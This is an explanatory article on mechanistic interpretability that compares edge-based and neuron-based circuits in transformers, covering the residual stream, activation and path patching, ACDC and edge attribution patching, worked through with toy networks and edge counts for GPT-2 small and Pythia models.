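# Edge-based and neuron-based circuits: what connections between model components show that individual neurons do not

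## What are the neurons, components and connections of a transformer?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one behaviour, such as putting a plural verb after a plural subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use the numbers inside a trained network to reconstruct the steps by which it reaches its output. Researchers describe circuits in two main ways. An edge-based circuit lists the connections that carry information between parts of the network, while a neuron-based circuit lists the individual units whose activity affects the behaviour. The two lists can look very different even for the same network and task, partly because the parts they list differ so much in size.

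Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Given *The keys on the cabinet*, a competent model gives *are* a higher logit than *is*. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses this prompt as its example of subject–verb agreement.

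A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers still use heavily, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A single head or a whole MLP block counts as one component.

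A component does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, m(i) is the output of its MLP block, and r(0) is the starting vector. This running sum, one for each token position, is the residual stream. In the field's shorthand a component *reads* from the stream when it takes the current sum as its input, and *writes* to the stream when it adds its output. After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into logits for the next token.

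Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At *cabinet*, a head multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a query. At that position and every earlier one, it multiplies the stream by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The larger the dot product of the query and a position's key, the more weight that position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at *cabinet*. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the query and key matrices together determine how a head routes information across positions, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes. If a head at *cabinet* puts most of its weight on *keys*, then information about *keys*, such as the fact that it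 is plural, reaches the position where the model has to choose a verb.

An MLP block works on each position separately. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out h(W_in x)

The matrix W_in turns the stream's 768 numbers into a longer list, 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small. The function h changes each of those numbers separately (the simplest version sets negative ones to zero). W_out, the down projection, then turns the list back into 768 numbers. An MLP neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers just before the down projection. Each neuron therefore responds to one direction in the stream and adds another direction to the stream in proportion to its activity. Many newer models, including Google's Gemma, have gated MLP blocks, which use two reading matrices instead of one, but *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes the same writing step for them, in which the block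 adds up one row of W_out per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's value. The value can be negative. One influential neuron in that study of agreement takes a negative value after a singular subject, which promotes singular verb forms.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives an example with all these parts, a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, an open model built for research. The circuit consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Some of the neurons act at the subject and amplify the signal for singular or plural. The head carries that signal to the position of the prediction, where other neurons raise the scores of the matching verb forms and some seem to oppose agreement. The circuit does nearly as well on tests of necessity and sufficiency as the starting set, which had about 6,000 times as many MLP neurons. Another head and neurons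 at the preposition also carry the agreement signal, so the circuit is not the complete mechanism, and the paper does not present it as one.

### From a running sum to a graph

Diagrams of neural networks usually show each layer connected to the next. The residual stream leads to a different picture, and it is easiest to see in a toy transformer with two layers, each with a single head and an MLP block. Write x for the starting vector and A₁, M₁, A₂, M₂ for what the four components add. (A head also takes in the sums at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.)

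```
A₁ = head₁(x)
M₁ = MLP₁(x + A₁)
A₂ = head₂(x + A₁ + M₁)
M₂ = MLP₂(x + A₁ + M₁ + A₂)
output = x + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂
```

Every term inside a bracket is a separate contribution to what the component receives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for turning this into a graph: wherever a function acts on a sum, f(a + b), one arrow goes from a to f and another from b to f. The toy model gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 arrows, counting those into the output, and ten of them skip over at least one component. The first head has direct arrows to the second MLP block and to the output because nothing in between erases its contribution.

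These arrows are the edges. The general formula, as Hanna and colleagues set it out, is that the input of a unit v is

v_in = Σ z_u, over all units u with an edge to v

where z_u is the output of u. It is only a restatement of the running sum, but it lets an experimenter treat each contribution as a separate object and change one while leaving the others alone.

Before each component reads the running sum, real transformers rescale it by an amount that depends on the input (layer normalisation). Circuit researchers count this rescaling as the first step inside the receiving component. Tan and colleagues point out that this keeps the graph exact. However, normalisation makes "virtual weights" less informative. A virtual weight is the product of the matrix by which one component writes and the matrix by which another reads. It would fully describe how the first component's output appears to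 the second if there were no normalisation, but with normalisation it holds only up to a factor that changes from prompt to prompt.

An edge in this full graph means only that one component's output forms part of another's input, which is true of practically every pair in which one comes before the other. Only experiments can show whether the edge carries anything useful for a given task.

### Tasks, corrupted inputs and patches

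In this literature, a task is more specific than an ability. Hanna and colleagues build each task from clean inputs, corrupted inputs, expected outputs and a metric. For subject-verb agreement, a clean input such as *The keys on the cabinet* elicits the behaviour of interest. The corrupted input, *The key on the cabinet*, makes a minimal change that calls for a different answer. The metric is the probability the model assigns to plural verbs minus the probability it assigns to singular ones. They want a continuous metric, so that small changes in the model produce small changes in the score. They also want tasks the model can already do, because otherwise there may be no behaviour to locate.

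The experiments then change activations, the values that units take on a particular input. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Patching replaces it with the value the same unit took on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs of the model. For the cabinet prompt, the first run processes the clean sentence and stores every activation, and the second does the same for the corrupted sentence. The third repeats one of these runs with a single activation swapped in from the other. In noising, the experimenter puts a head's corrupted output into the clean run. If *are* then loses its lead over *is*, the model needed that head's clean output. In denoising, the experimenter restores one clean activation in the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring back the right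 answer.

The choice of replacement can change the result. Hanna and colleagues object to zero ablation because activations in a working model are seldom zero, so a drop in performance may only mean that later layers received inputs unlike any in training. They note that replacing activations with averages can cause a milder form of the same problem. Patching avoids it by using a value the model actually produced. But patching needs matched pairs of prompts, and Arora and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to write these for many interesting behaviours in ordinary text. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a head that signals "a verb comes next" produces nearly the same output after *keys* as after *key*, so swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing, however much the model depends on the head.

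An experimenter can patch an edge as well as a unit. Patching a unit changes its output for every later component that reads it, whereas patching an edge changes what a single reader receives. To test a whole set of edges at once, Hanna and colleagues give each unit v the input

v_in = Σ z_u (edges in the circuit) + Σ z′_u (all other edges)

where z is the activation in the current run and z′ the stored activation from the corrupted prompt. Under this formula a head can send its clean output to one MLP block and its corrupted output to another in the same run.

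A circuit is usually defined as the smallest subgraph that keeps the model's behaviour on a task when the experimenter ablates or patches everything outside it. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives. According to Hanna and colleagues, circuits are generally no more than 5% of the model. Testing every edge separately would take one model run per edge, so most methods rank edges or units by a quickly computed estimate of their effect and keep the highest-ranked ones.

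Some papers report a circuit without reporting edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines the circuit as a set of nodes selected by their scores, and includes all the edges between them in the full graph. Depending on the paper, "the circuit" may be a set of edges, of whole components or of neurons.

### Two units that share the name "neuron"

"Neuron" is more confusing, because it refers to two quite different units. Arora and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, use it to mean an MLP neuron in the sense above, a hidden activation before the down projection. Hanna and colleagues mostly study edges between components, but they repeat their analysis for "neurons", by which they mean individual entries of the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. "Output coordinate" is a less confusing name for such an entry.

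GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, all in its MLP blocks (12 blocks with 3,072 hidden activations each). It has 119,808 output coordinates, because each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks outputs 768 numbers. Each output coordinate of an MLP block is a weighted sum over all 3,072 of the block's neurons, and each neuron contributes to all 768 coordinates. Neurons and output coordinates therefore don't correspond one to one, and ablating one coordinate removes a small part of every neuron's contribution to the block's output.

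There is also reason to expect MLP neurons and MLP output coordinates to behave differently in experiments. The function h acts on each MLP neuron individually, which makes the single neuron a natural unit of the computation. Nothing comparable picks out single coordinates of the residual stream. Components read the stream through matrices, so (normalisation aside) one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. A set of axes that the architecture does single out is called a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues tested both units on subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and their circuits of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than their circuits of MLP output coordinates. They offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis to explain the gap. Because the gap is so large, results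 about one kind of unit do not carry over to the other. Hanna and colleagues found that going down to "neurons" did not make their circuits any sparser, but their "neurons" were output coordinates, so the question remains open for MLP neurons.

Sizes also depend on how token positions are counted. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. Li and Subramani count it once, so the models they study have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, compared with 234 to 1,188 components.

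### How many connections there are

A head reads the stream three times, for its query, key and value. Many researchers draw these as three separate edges from every earlier component, so that a circuit can show which of the three inputs mattered. This convention and the rules already given determine the number of possible edges in GPT-2 small.

A head in the first layer has only one source, the starting vectors. Each layer adds thirteen sources (twelve heads and an MLP block) for the layers after it, so a head has 14 sources in the second layer, 27 in the third and 144 in the twelfth. Summed over the twelve layers, this gives 870. With twelve heads per layer and three inputs per head, there are 870 × 12 × 3 = 31,320 edges into heads. An MLP block has the same sources as the heads in its layer and also reads those twelve heads, which gives 870 + 144 = 1,014 edges into MLP blocks. The output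 reads the starting vectors, all 144 heads and all 12 MLP blocks, which adds 157 edges. The total is 32,491 edges, over 96% of which end in attention heads. This agrees with the percentages that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-2, where a subgraph of 1,158 edges makes up 3.56% of the graph.

Pythia-160m also has twelve layers of twelve heads, but Bayat Makou and colleagues list only 11,467 edges for it. Two changes to the calculation reproduce this figure exactly, along with the figures for the other four Pythia models in the study. The first merges the query, key and value inputs into a single edge, which removes 20,880 edges. The second drops the edges from heads to the MLP block in the same layer, which removes 144. The second change reflects Pythia's architecture, in which the heads and MLP block of a layer run in parallel and neither receives the other's output. The first is the analyst's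 choice, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two graphs.

These numbers also don't reliably increase with model size. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, and its graph has 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m. Widening the layers adds parameters and MLP neurons but no edges between components.

Other choices of node give other graphs of GPT-2 small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) leaves out the MLP blocks and keeps the 144 attention heads, with separate query, key and value channels between them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, so its graph grows with the length of the prompt. The figure below for that graph is for prompts from the indirect object identification task. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary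 and John, and ends just before naming the person John gives something to, so the model has to supply *Mary*.

| Nodes in the graph of GPT-2 small | Inputs to a head | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, MLP blocks, input, output | separate | 32,491 |
| Heads, MLP blocks, input, output | merged | 11,611 |
| Heads only (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*) | separate | 28,512 |
| Components at each token position (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*) | separate | about 585,000 to 593,000 |
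| MLP neurons only, pairs in different layers | none | about 620 million |

A circuit can contain only the nodes and edges of the graph the analyst chooses. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, for example, has 18 neurons and one attention head. In a graph of heads alone, it would be a single node with no edges. A graph of whole components would include the head and the MLP blocks that contain the 18 neurons, but it could not separate those neurons from the thousands in the same blocks that have nothing to do with agreement.

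Even with the graph fixed, researchers have to decide which edges to include in a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) redraws an earlier, hand-made circuit of GPT-2 small for the Greater-Than task, where the model reads that a war lasted from 1842 to the year 18– and should continue with a number above 42. The original description included all connections from earlier layers into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Including them all would have made them more than half of the circuit, so as a compromise the redrawn version, which has 262 edges, includes only those from early MLP blocks.

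The count in the last row of the table has shaped the field most. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of different layers, each with 3,072 × 3,072 pairs of neurons, for a total of 622,854,144. This excludes the paths through attention heads by which a neuron at one position can affect a neuron at another. Tan and colleagues note that a neuron-level graph can exceed billions of edges even for a relatively small language model. Hanna and colleagues left out edges between the neurons they studied because computing them was not feasible. Most edge circuits connect whole heads and MLP blocks, and many neuron circuits have no edges at all, because of computational limits as much as principle.

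## What can a connection show that a list of important neurons cannot?

Many neuron circuits have no edges. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show some of what an analyst loses by leaving the edges out. Each has an input x, two units a and b, and an output y.

```
Chain:        a = x    b = a    y = b
Conjunction:  a = x    b = x    y = a · b
```

Let x be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Both networks then output the same value as x. Noising runs the network on the clean input and replaces one unit's value with its corrupted value, 0. In the chain, setting a to 0 makes b and therefore y 0, and setting b to 0 makes y 0 directly. In the conjunction, setting either unit to 0 makes the product 0. Ranking units this way gives the same list for both networks, with a and b both fully important.

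Recording the units' activity doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because a and b equal x in both. The difference is that b's input is a in the chain but x in the conjunction. We can detect this by drawing both networks as the same graph, with an edge from every value to every later unit as in a transformer, and sending the corrupted value along one edge at a time.

| Edge that carries the corrupted value | y in the chain | y in the conjunction |
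|---|---|---|
| x → a | 0 | 0 |
| x → b | 1 | 0 |
| a → b | 0 | 1 |
| a → y | 1 | 0 |
| b → y | 0 | 0 |

The networks differ in three of the five rows. Corrupting a → b breaks the chain and leaves the conjunction untouched.

### Total and direct effects

The theory of causation has names for what the two experiments measure. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes the total effect of one variable on another from the part that travels directly and the part that travels through variables in between. For unit a, with clean value a and corrupted value a′, and with b(a) for the value b takes when a has a given value, the definitions are

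total = y(a′, b(a′)) − y(a, b(a))
direct = y(a′, b(a)) − y(a, b(a))
indirect = y(a, b(a′)) − y(a, b(a))

The total effect of a on y is −1 in both networks. In the chain, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is −1. In the conjunction, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0. Ordinary unit patching measures the total effect, so it gives the same result for both networks.

Pearl also explains why edges need their own kind of intervention. An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding all the intermediate variables constant, but holding variables constant can't isolate an indirect effect, because the direct link stays active. Pearl instead changes the inputs to each function, sending the new value along some links and the old value along the others, without fixing any variables. The edge patching formula for transformers describes the same operation.

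*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, applies the idea to pairs of attention heads. To measure the connection from head h to a later head r, it runs the original prompt with h's output taken from another prompt and every other head frozen at its original output, and records what r would compute. It then runs the original prompt again, patches only r to the recorded value, and measures the change in the difference between the two names' logits. To measure h's direct effect on the logits, it uses the final state of the residual stream as the receiver instead of r. Which effects count as direct depends on the choice of graph. The procedure freezes heads but recomputes MLP blocks, so an influence that passes from h through an MLP block to r still counts as direct.

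Patching units can distinguish the chain from the conjunction if the experimenter uses denoising. Restoring either unit in the corrupted run of the chain brings y back to 1, while in the conjunction restoring only one unit does not, because the other is still 0. So a is necessary in both networks but sufficient on its own only in the chain. The two lists are identical only if the experimenter uses noising alone. Most circuit discovery relies on noising, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

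An experimenter who has patched in both directions could even infer that the chain contains some link between a and b. Without a link, corrupting a in the clean run and restoring b in the corrupted run would leave the same state (a = 0, b = 1) and therefore the same output, but in the chain the outputs are 0 and 1. This inference requires that x reach y only through a and b, which hardly ever holds for two units of a transformer. It also doesn't show which unit comes first. A chain that runs through b and then a gives identical results for every unit patch, so only the order of the layers would distinguish the two.

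### Does a set of units already imply a graph?

Someone who works with neuron circuits could object that a list of units already defines a graph. The model's architecture determines which units can receive input from which others, so the graph can consist of every edge in the full model that runs between two listed units. Li and Subramani build their circuits this way.

This procedure gives the same graph for both networks in the first pair. Both have the units a and b, so both inherit a → b, a → y and the other edges, including those they don't use. The same happens with a transformer's full graph, where practically every component has an edge to every later one. Inherited graphs like these add no information to the list of units and their order. The objection would hold for a network where most connections were missing, because the missing connections would rule out most routes.

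Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a version of the point for networks with a running sum. Two layers f₀ and f₁ compute

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Both layers may matter to the output while f₁ makes no use of f₀, for instance because f₁ is an attention layer that reads directions in which f₀ writes nothing. To test this, they give every path from input to output its own copy of the input:

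f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If x₃ can take the value from the corrupted prompt without changing the output, then the path through both layers is unimportant, even though each layer matters on its own. A set of nodes cannot express that finding, which is why they call sets of paths "strictly more expressive".

In the toy networks, the weights show that the conjunction's b does not depend on a. In a real model, the weights show what a unit could pick up, up to the rescaling by layer normalisation, but whether anything useful passes between two units on a given task also depends on the inputs. However, leaving an unused edge in a circuit does not change its output, so an analyst who only wants to know which units are enough to perform the task can keep all the edges between them.

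### Same edges, different contents

The second pair reverses the situation.

```
Copying:     a = x        b = a        y = b
Inverting:   a = 1 − x    b = 1 − a    y = b
```

On the clean input, a is 1 in the copying network and 0 in the inverting one, while b and y are 1 in both. Patching a, or any of the edges x → a, a → b and b → y, turns y from 1 to 0 in both networks, and from 0 to 1 in the denoising direction. The two networks therefore have the same important units and edges, with effects of the same size. Telling them apart requires looking at a's activity, because a is active when x is present in the copying network and when x is absent in the inverting one.

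The difference between the two networks matters in practice when an experimenter sets a to a fixed value, even though a carries the same single bit in both. Replacing a by zero on the clean input destroys the output of the copying network but has no effect on the inverting one, where a was already zero. Increasing a promotes y in the copying network and suppresses it in the inverting one. The agreement neuron that takes a negative value after a singular subject is a real case where the experimenter needs to know the sign.

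What an edge carries can also be ambiguous in a more serious way. *Keys* and *key* differ both in number and in whether they end in *s*, so a unit that detects plurals and a unit that detects a final *s* would have the same edge effects on this pair of prompts. *Children* and *child* would separate them, because the unit that detects a final *s* would not respond to either word. An edge effect on one kind of pair shows only that some difference between the prompts travelled along the edge.

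A small experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrates how a head's measured effect depends on the input chosen for contrast. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as *The organization estimates that 40-*, which the model continues with a number about 88% of the time. When they patched in the activity of one of two middle-layer heads from a prompt with a different number, that share did not change. When they instead took the head's activity from a run with random noise added to the input, so that the input might no longer represent a number, the share fell to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. They speculate that these heads help the model recognise that *some* number precedes the hyphen. The drops are modest, but swapping numbers alone would not have shown that either head mattered.

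The two toy pairs show that "the neuron is important" can mean two different things. A unit encodes a piece of information if its activity varies with that information, and the network routes the information if the unit passes it to another unit that uses it. Edge effects are evidence of routing, and activity over many inputs is evidence of encoding. Even together, they don't show what operation each unit performs on what it receives. *Implementational Mode*, an online guide to what different kinds of evidence in interpretability can establish, therefore ranks a wiring diagram above a list of important heads but below an algorithm. An algorithm needs the wiring, the operations and a demonstration that together they suffice for the behaviour. According to the guide, patching the claimed path should also have a much larger effect than patching other paths of the same length from the same sender.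 Otherwise the experiment has shown only that the sender matters.

A unit can encode information that the rest of the model doesn't use. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activity. If we added a unit c = x to the chain and no other unit took c as input, a probe would recover x from c without error, but patching c would change nothing. A probe's success therefore shows that a unit contains information, not whether the model uses it there. Two units that are active together also don't need to be connected. They may respond separately to the same input, as a and b do in the conjunction.

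A lack of effect also doesn't prove that the output doesn't use a component. Suppose the output is y = max(b, c), so it does use c. Putting c's corrupted value into the clean run still changes nothing, because b keeps y at 1. Restoring c's clean value in the corrupted run (denoising) does reveal the connection, because y rises from 0 to 1.

### Effects that belong to several edges at once

Noising only the edge from c to y would also miss the link, because an edge effect describes one sender and one receiver and leaves out b. The table gives the change in y for three ways an output can combine two units that both equal x.

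| Output | Corrupt one edge in the clean run | Corrupt both | Restore one edge in the corrupted run | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a · b (AND) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a, b) (OR) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b) / 2 (adder) | −½ | −1 | ½ | 1 |

The two single effects add up to the joint effect only in the last row. For AND, they add up to twice the joint effect under noising and to zero under denoising, and for OR the reverse is true. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) concludes that noising finds all the parts of an AND circuit in one pass, and denoising finds all the parts of an OR circuit.

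Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, as an example in Pearl's paper shows. A patient takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives him a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If he gets the drug but his aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, he doesn't recover, so the direct effect is zero. If he gets the aspirin without the drug, he doesn't recover either, so the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is a full recovery, counted as 1. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. Here the reverse change is from treated to untreated and its direct effect is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In linear models, this rule reduces to adding the direct and indirect effects.

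Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with equal numbers of edges. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as adders. Then they removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing a second adder edge made the change much larger. The results for single removals partly follow from the sorting, since noising misses edges whose removal has little effect. The results for pairs are better evidence that the edges really combine in these ways. The classes are approximate, because some adders are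 misclassified whenever one search returns more edges than the other.

They then compared these edges with the roles that earlier work had given to the heads. OR gates received edges almost exclusively from heads with the same role, as expected of backups, while AND gates typically combined heads with different roles. Backups also make a circuit found by noising partly arbitrary. One edge of an OR gate is enough to keep the output intact, so a search for a small circuit can drop the others, and the edge it keeps may depend on the search order or the random starting point. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the same problem with a majority vote. If five identical units vote, any three reproduce the result, so there are ten equally small and faithful circuits, and each leaves out two units that do the same work as the rest.

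Single edges can also fail to show where a signal goes after it enters a node. Suppose a head m carries two signals, p and q, to two later units, r and s, and y = r + s. In one network, r uses p and s uses q. In another, r uses q and s uses p. If p and q are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting any one of the four edges lowers y from 2 to 1 in both networks. Corrupting the path p → m → r lowers y only in the first. Splitting m into one unit per signal would also distinguish the networks, so this limit depends on how finely the model is divided into nodes.

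An obvious remedy is to use a structure that can represent groups of neurons. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses directed simplicial complexes. These extend a graph with triangles, which represent two neurons jointly affecting a third, and with higher-dimensional shapes for larger groups. To test a group, Bleher changes the input until the group becomes inactive and checks whether another neuron has changed. He built two networks by hand, with seven and eight hidden neurons, that sort points in the plane into quadrants. He then compared the edges of their complexes with the results of four standard circuit-discovery methods.

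In 26 of 32 comparisons, the standard method kept every edge of the complex that a circuit could contain. A random choice of equally many connections would have done so with a probability between 0.002 and 0.12, depending on the inputs. This agreement is good, but it covers only the edges from a neuron to one that receives its output directly, which make up a third to a half of the complex's edges. Others run within a layer or backwards, where the network has no connection. For example, the neuron for the upper right quadrant has an edge back to the neuron that detects x > 0, because no change in the input can silence the first without also lowering the second. Such an edge is evidence of shared information but not of a route.

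The triangles don't yet solve the problem of joint effects. The upper right quadrant is a conjunction (x > 0 and y > 0), but the complex has no triangle for it. The construction allows a triangle only if all its sides are present, and the two detectors have no effect on each other, so the conjunction appears as two separate edges, just as in an ordinary circuit. For the triangles that do appear, the test shows that silencing two neurons together has an effect, but doesn't compare it with the effect of silencing each alone. Bleher reports both problems. He also finds that untrained networks produce complexes of similar size. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Another obstacle is the number of candidate triangles. The MLP neurons of GPT-2 small form about 50 trillion ordered triples,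 roughly 80,000 times the number of pairs, which was already large enough to keep most researchers from testing edges between neurons.

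## How are the important connections and the important neurons found?

The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch every candidate in turn and keep the ones with the largest effects. For a unit u and a metric m, noising measures

effect of u = m(clean run with u corrupted) − m(clean run)

The experimenter averages this over many pairs of prompts. For each pair, two runs store the activations. In GPT-2 small, it then takes 156 more runs to test all the heads and MLP blocks, 32,491 to test all the edges, or 36,864 to test all the MLP neurons. Larger models usually need more runs, and each run takes more compute. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could run exact edge patching only on the two smallest of their four models, GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

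### Working backwards from the output

Researchers who search by hand avoid most of these runs by starting at the output. With path patching, they first measure each head's direct effect on the logits. They then treat the heads with the largest effects as receivers, test which earlier heads influence the output through them, and repeat this for those earlier heads. The procedure used in the indirect object identification work needs two runs for each pair of heads, so testing all 132 earlier heads against one receiver in the last layer of GPT-2 small takes 264 runs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider path patching efficient enough for real models, but the researcher still has to decide which receivers to follow. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads, so other experiments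 are needed to find out what they do.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that automates the same search. It takes a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ, and returns a circuit.

1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, go through the incoming edges, beginning with those from the latest layers.
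3. Remove one edge temporarily by sending the corrupted value along it, while all the edges removed earlier also carry corrupted values.
4. Compare the circuit's predictions with the full model's. If removing the edge has increased the difference by less than τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.

The measure of difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found. The redrawn manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out most of them at that threshold.

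When two edges back each other up, as in y = max(b, c), ranking edges by their individual noising effects gives both a score of zero and can lose both. ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so it drops whichever of the two it tests first. The output then depends on the other edge, so ACDC keeps it. In one of the paper's experiments, the order of testing affected the result.

ACDC's results also depend on which activations replace the original ones. The paper includes two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits are known in advance. ACDC did poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted prompts, but when it used zeros it recovered the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold.

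The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once, so it needs about one run of the model per edge, and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly describes the amount of computation as exponential in the number of nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues still needed about 736 GPU-hours for the pipeline that extracted their 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They also had to choose the threshold τ, and tried eleven values for each model. Moving to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three. Small losses also add up over thousands of removals. For Pythia-160m they chose a threshold of 0.00063, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.28 from the full model, over 400 times the threshold.

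### Estimating every effect at once

Syed and colleagues replace the thousands of runs with a calculation based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in a vector changes. Corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′_u − z_u, the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs. If the metric responded in a straight line, the effect would be this difference multiplied by the gradient at v's input:

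score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v m

The dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply all the outputs. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, supplies the gradient at every reader's input. This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), therefore gives estimates for all 32,491 edges in three passes. The analyst then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model without attention heads, uses a binary search over the sorted edges to find the smallest set that reaches a chosen level of performance.

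Scores for units need only a different gradient. Hanna and colleagues (2025) use the gradient at the sender's *output*, ∇_u m:

score(u) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_u m
score(u, i) = (z′_u,i − z_u,i) × (∇_u m)_i

The formula for score(u) applies to a whole component, and score(u, i) applies to a single output coordinate i. An MLP neuron's score is likewise the change in its activity multiplied by the gradient at that neuron. An analyst can list either edges or units after the same three passes.

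### Edge scores and unit scores are totals of one table

A component's edge scores and coordinate scores are closely related. The relation below follows from the formulas, but Hanna and colleagues do not report it.

Write Δ_i for the change in coordinate i of u's output, and g_v,i for the gradient at coordinate i of reader v's input. The input of v is a plain sum of earlier outputs. A small increase in coordinate i of u's output therefore increases coordinate i of every reader's input by the same amount. By the chain rule, the gradient at u's output is the sum of the gradients at its readers' inputs:

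(∇_u m)_i = Σ g_v,i, over all readers v of u

We can arrange the products Δ_i × g_v,i in a table with a row for each coordinate i of u's output and a column for each reader v. Column v sums to the score of the edge from u to v, row i sums to the score of coordinate i, and the whole table sums to the score of component u.

Positive and negative cells can cancel in one set of totals but not in the other. Suppose u has two coordinates and two readers, A and B.

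| | Reader A | Reader B | Coordinate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Edge score** | **+2** | **−2** | |

Here both edges matter, in opposite directions, but both coordinates score zero because each helps through one reader exactly as much as it hurts through the other. With different cell values, both coordinates can matter while both edges score zero.

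| | Reader A | Reader B | Coordinate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Coordinate 2 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| **Edge score** | **0** | **0** | |

Now both coordinates have large scores, but both edges have scores of zero because the two coordinates cancel at each reader. The whole component scores zero in both tables, so a search over components would drop u in both cases.

If the metric responds linearly, corrupting coordinate 1 in the upper table leaves the metric unchanged, and so does corrupting either edge in the lower table, so these zeros are exact. An edge search and a unit search can therefore give different results for the same component even when neither has any estimation error.

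However, the result in the lower table depends on the choice of axes. Its cells could come from a change of Δ = (1, 1) and a gradient of (3, −3) at both readers. Rotating the axes of the residual stream by 45 degrees puts all of Δ along one new axis and both gradients along the other. Every cell becomes zero, and so do the coordinate scores of +6 and −6, although the model computes exactly what it did before (normalisation aside). The rotation can't change edge scores, because it leaves dot products unchanged. A high score for an output coordinate may therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

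MLP neurons don't have this problem, and the same table works for them. Let Δh_j be the change in the activity of neuron j, and w_j the direction that it adds to the stream, which is its row of W_out. The change in the block's output is the sum of Δh_j × w_j over all its neurons, so the cell for neuron j and reader v is

Δh_j × (w_j · g_v)

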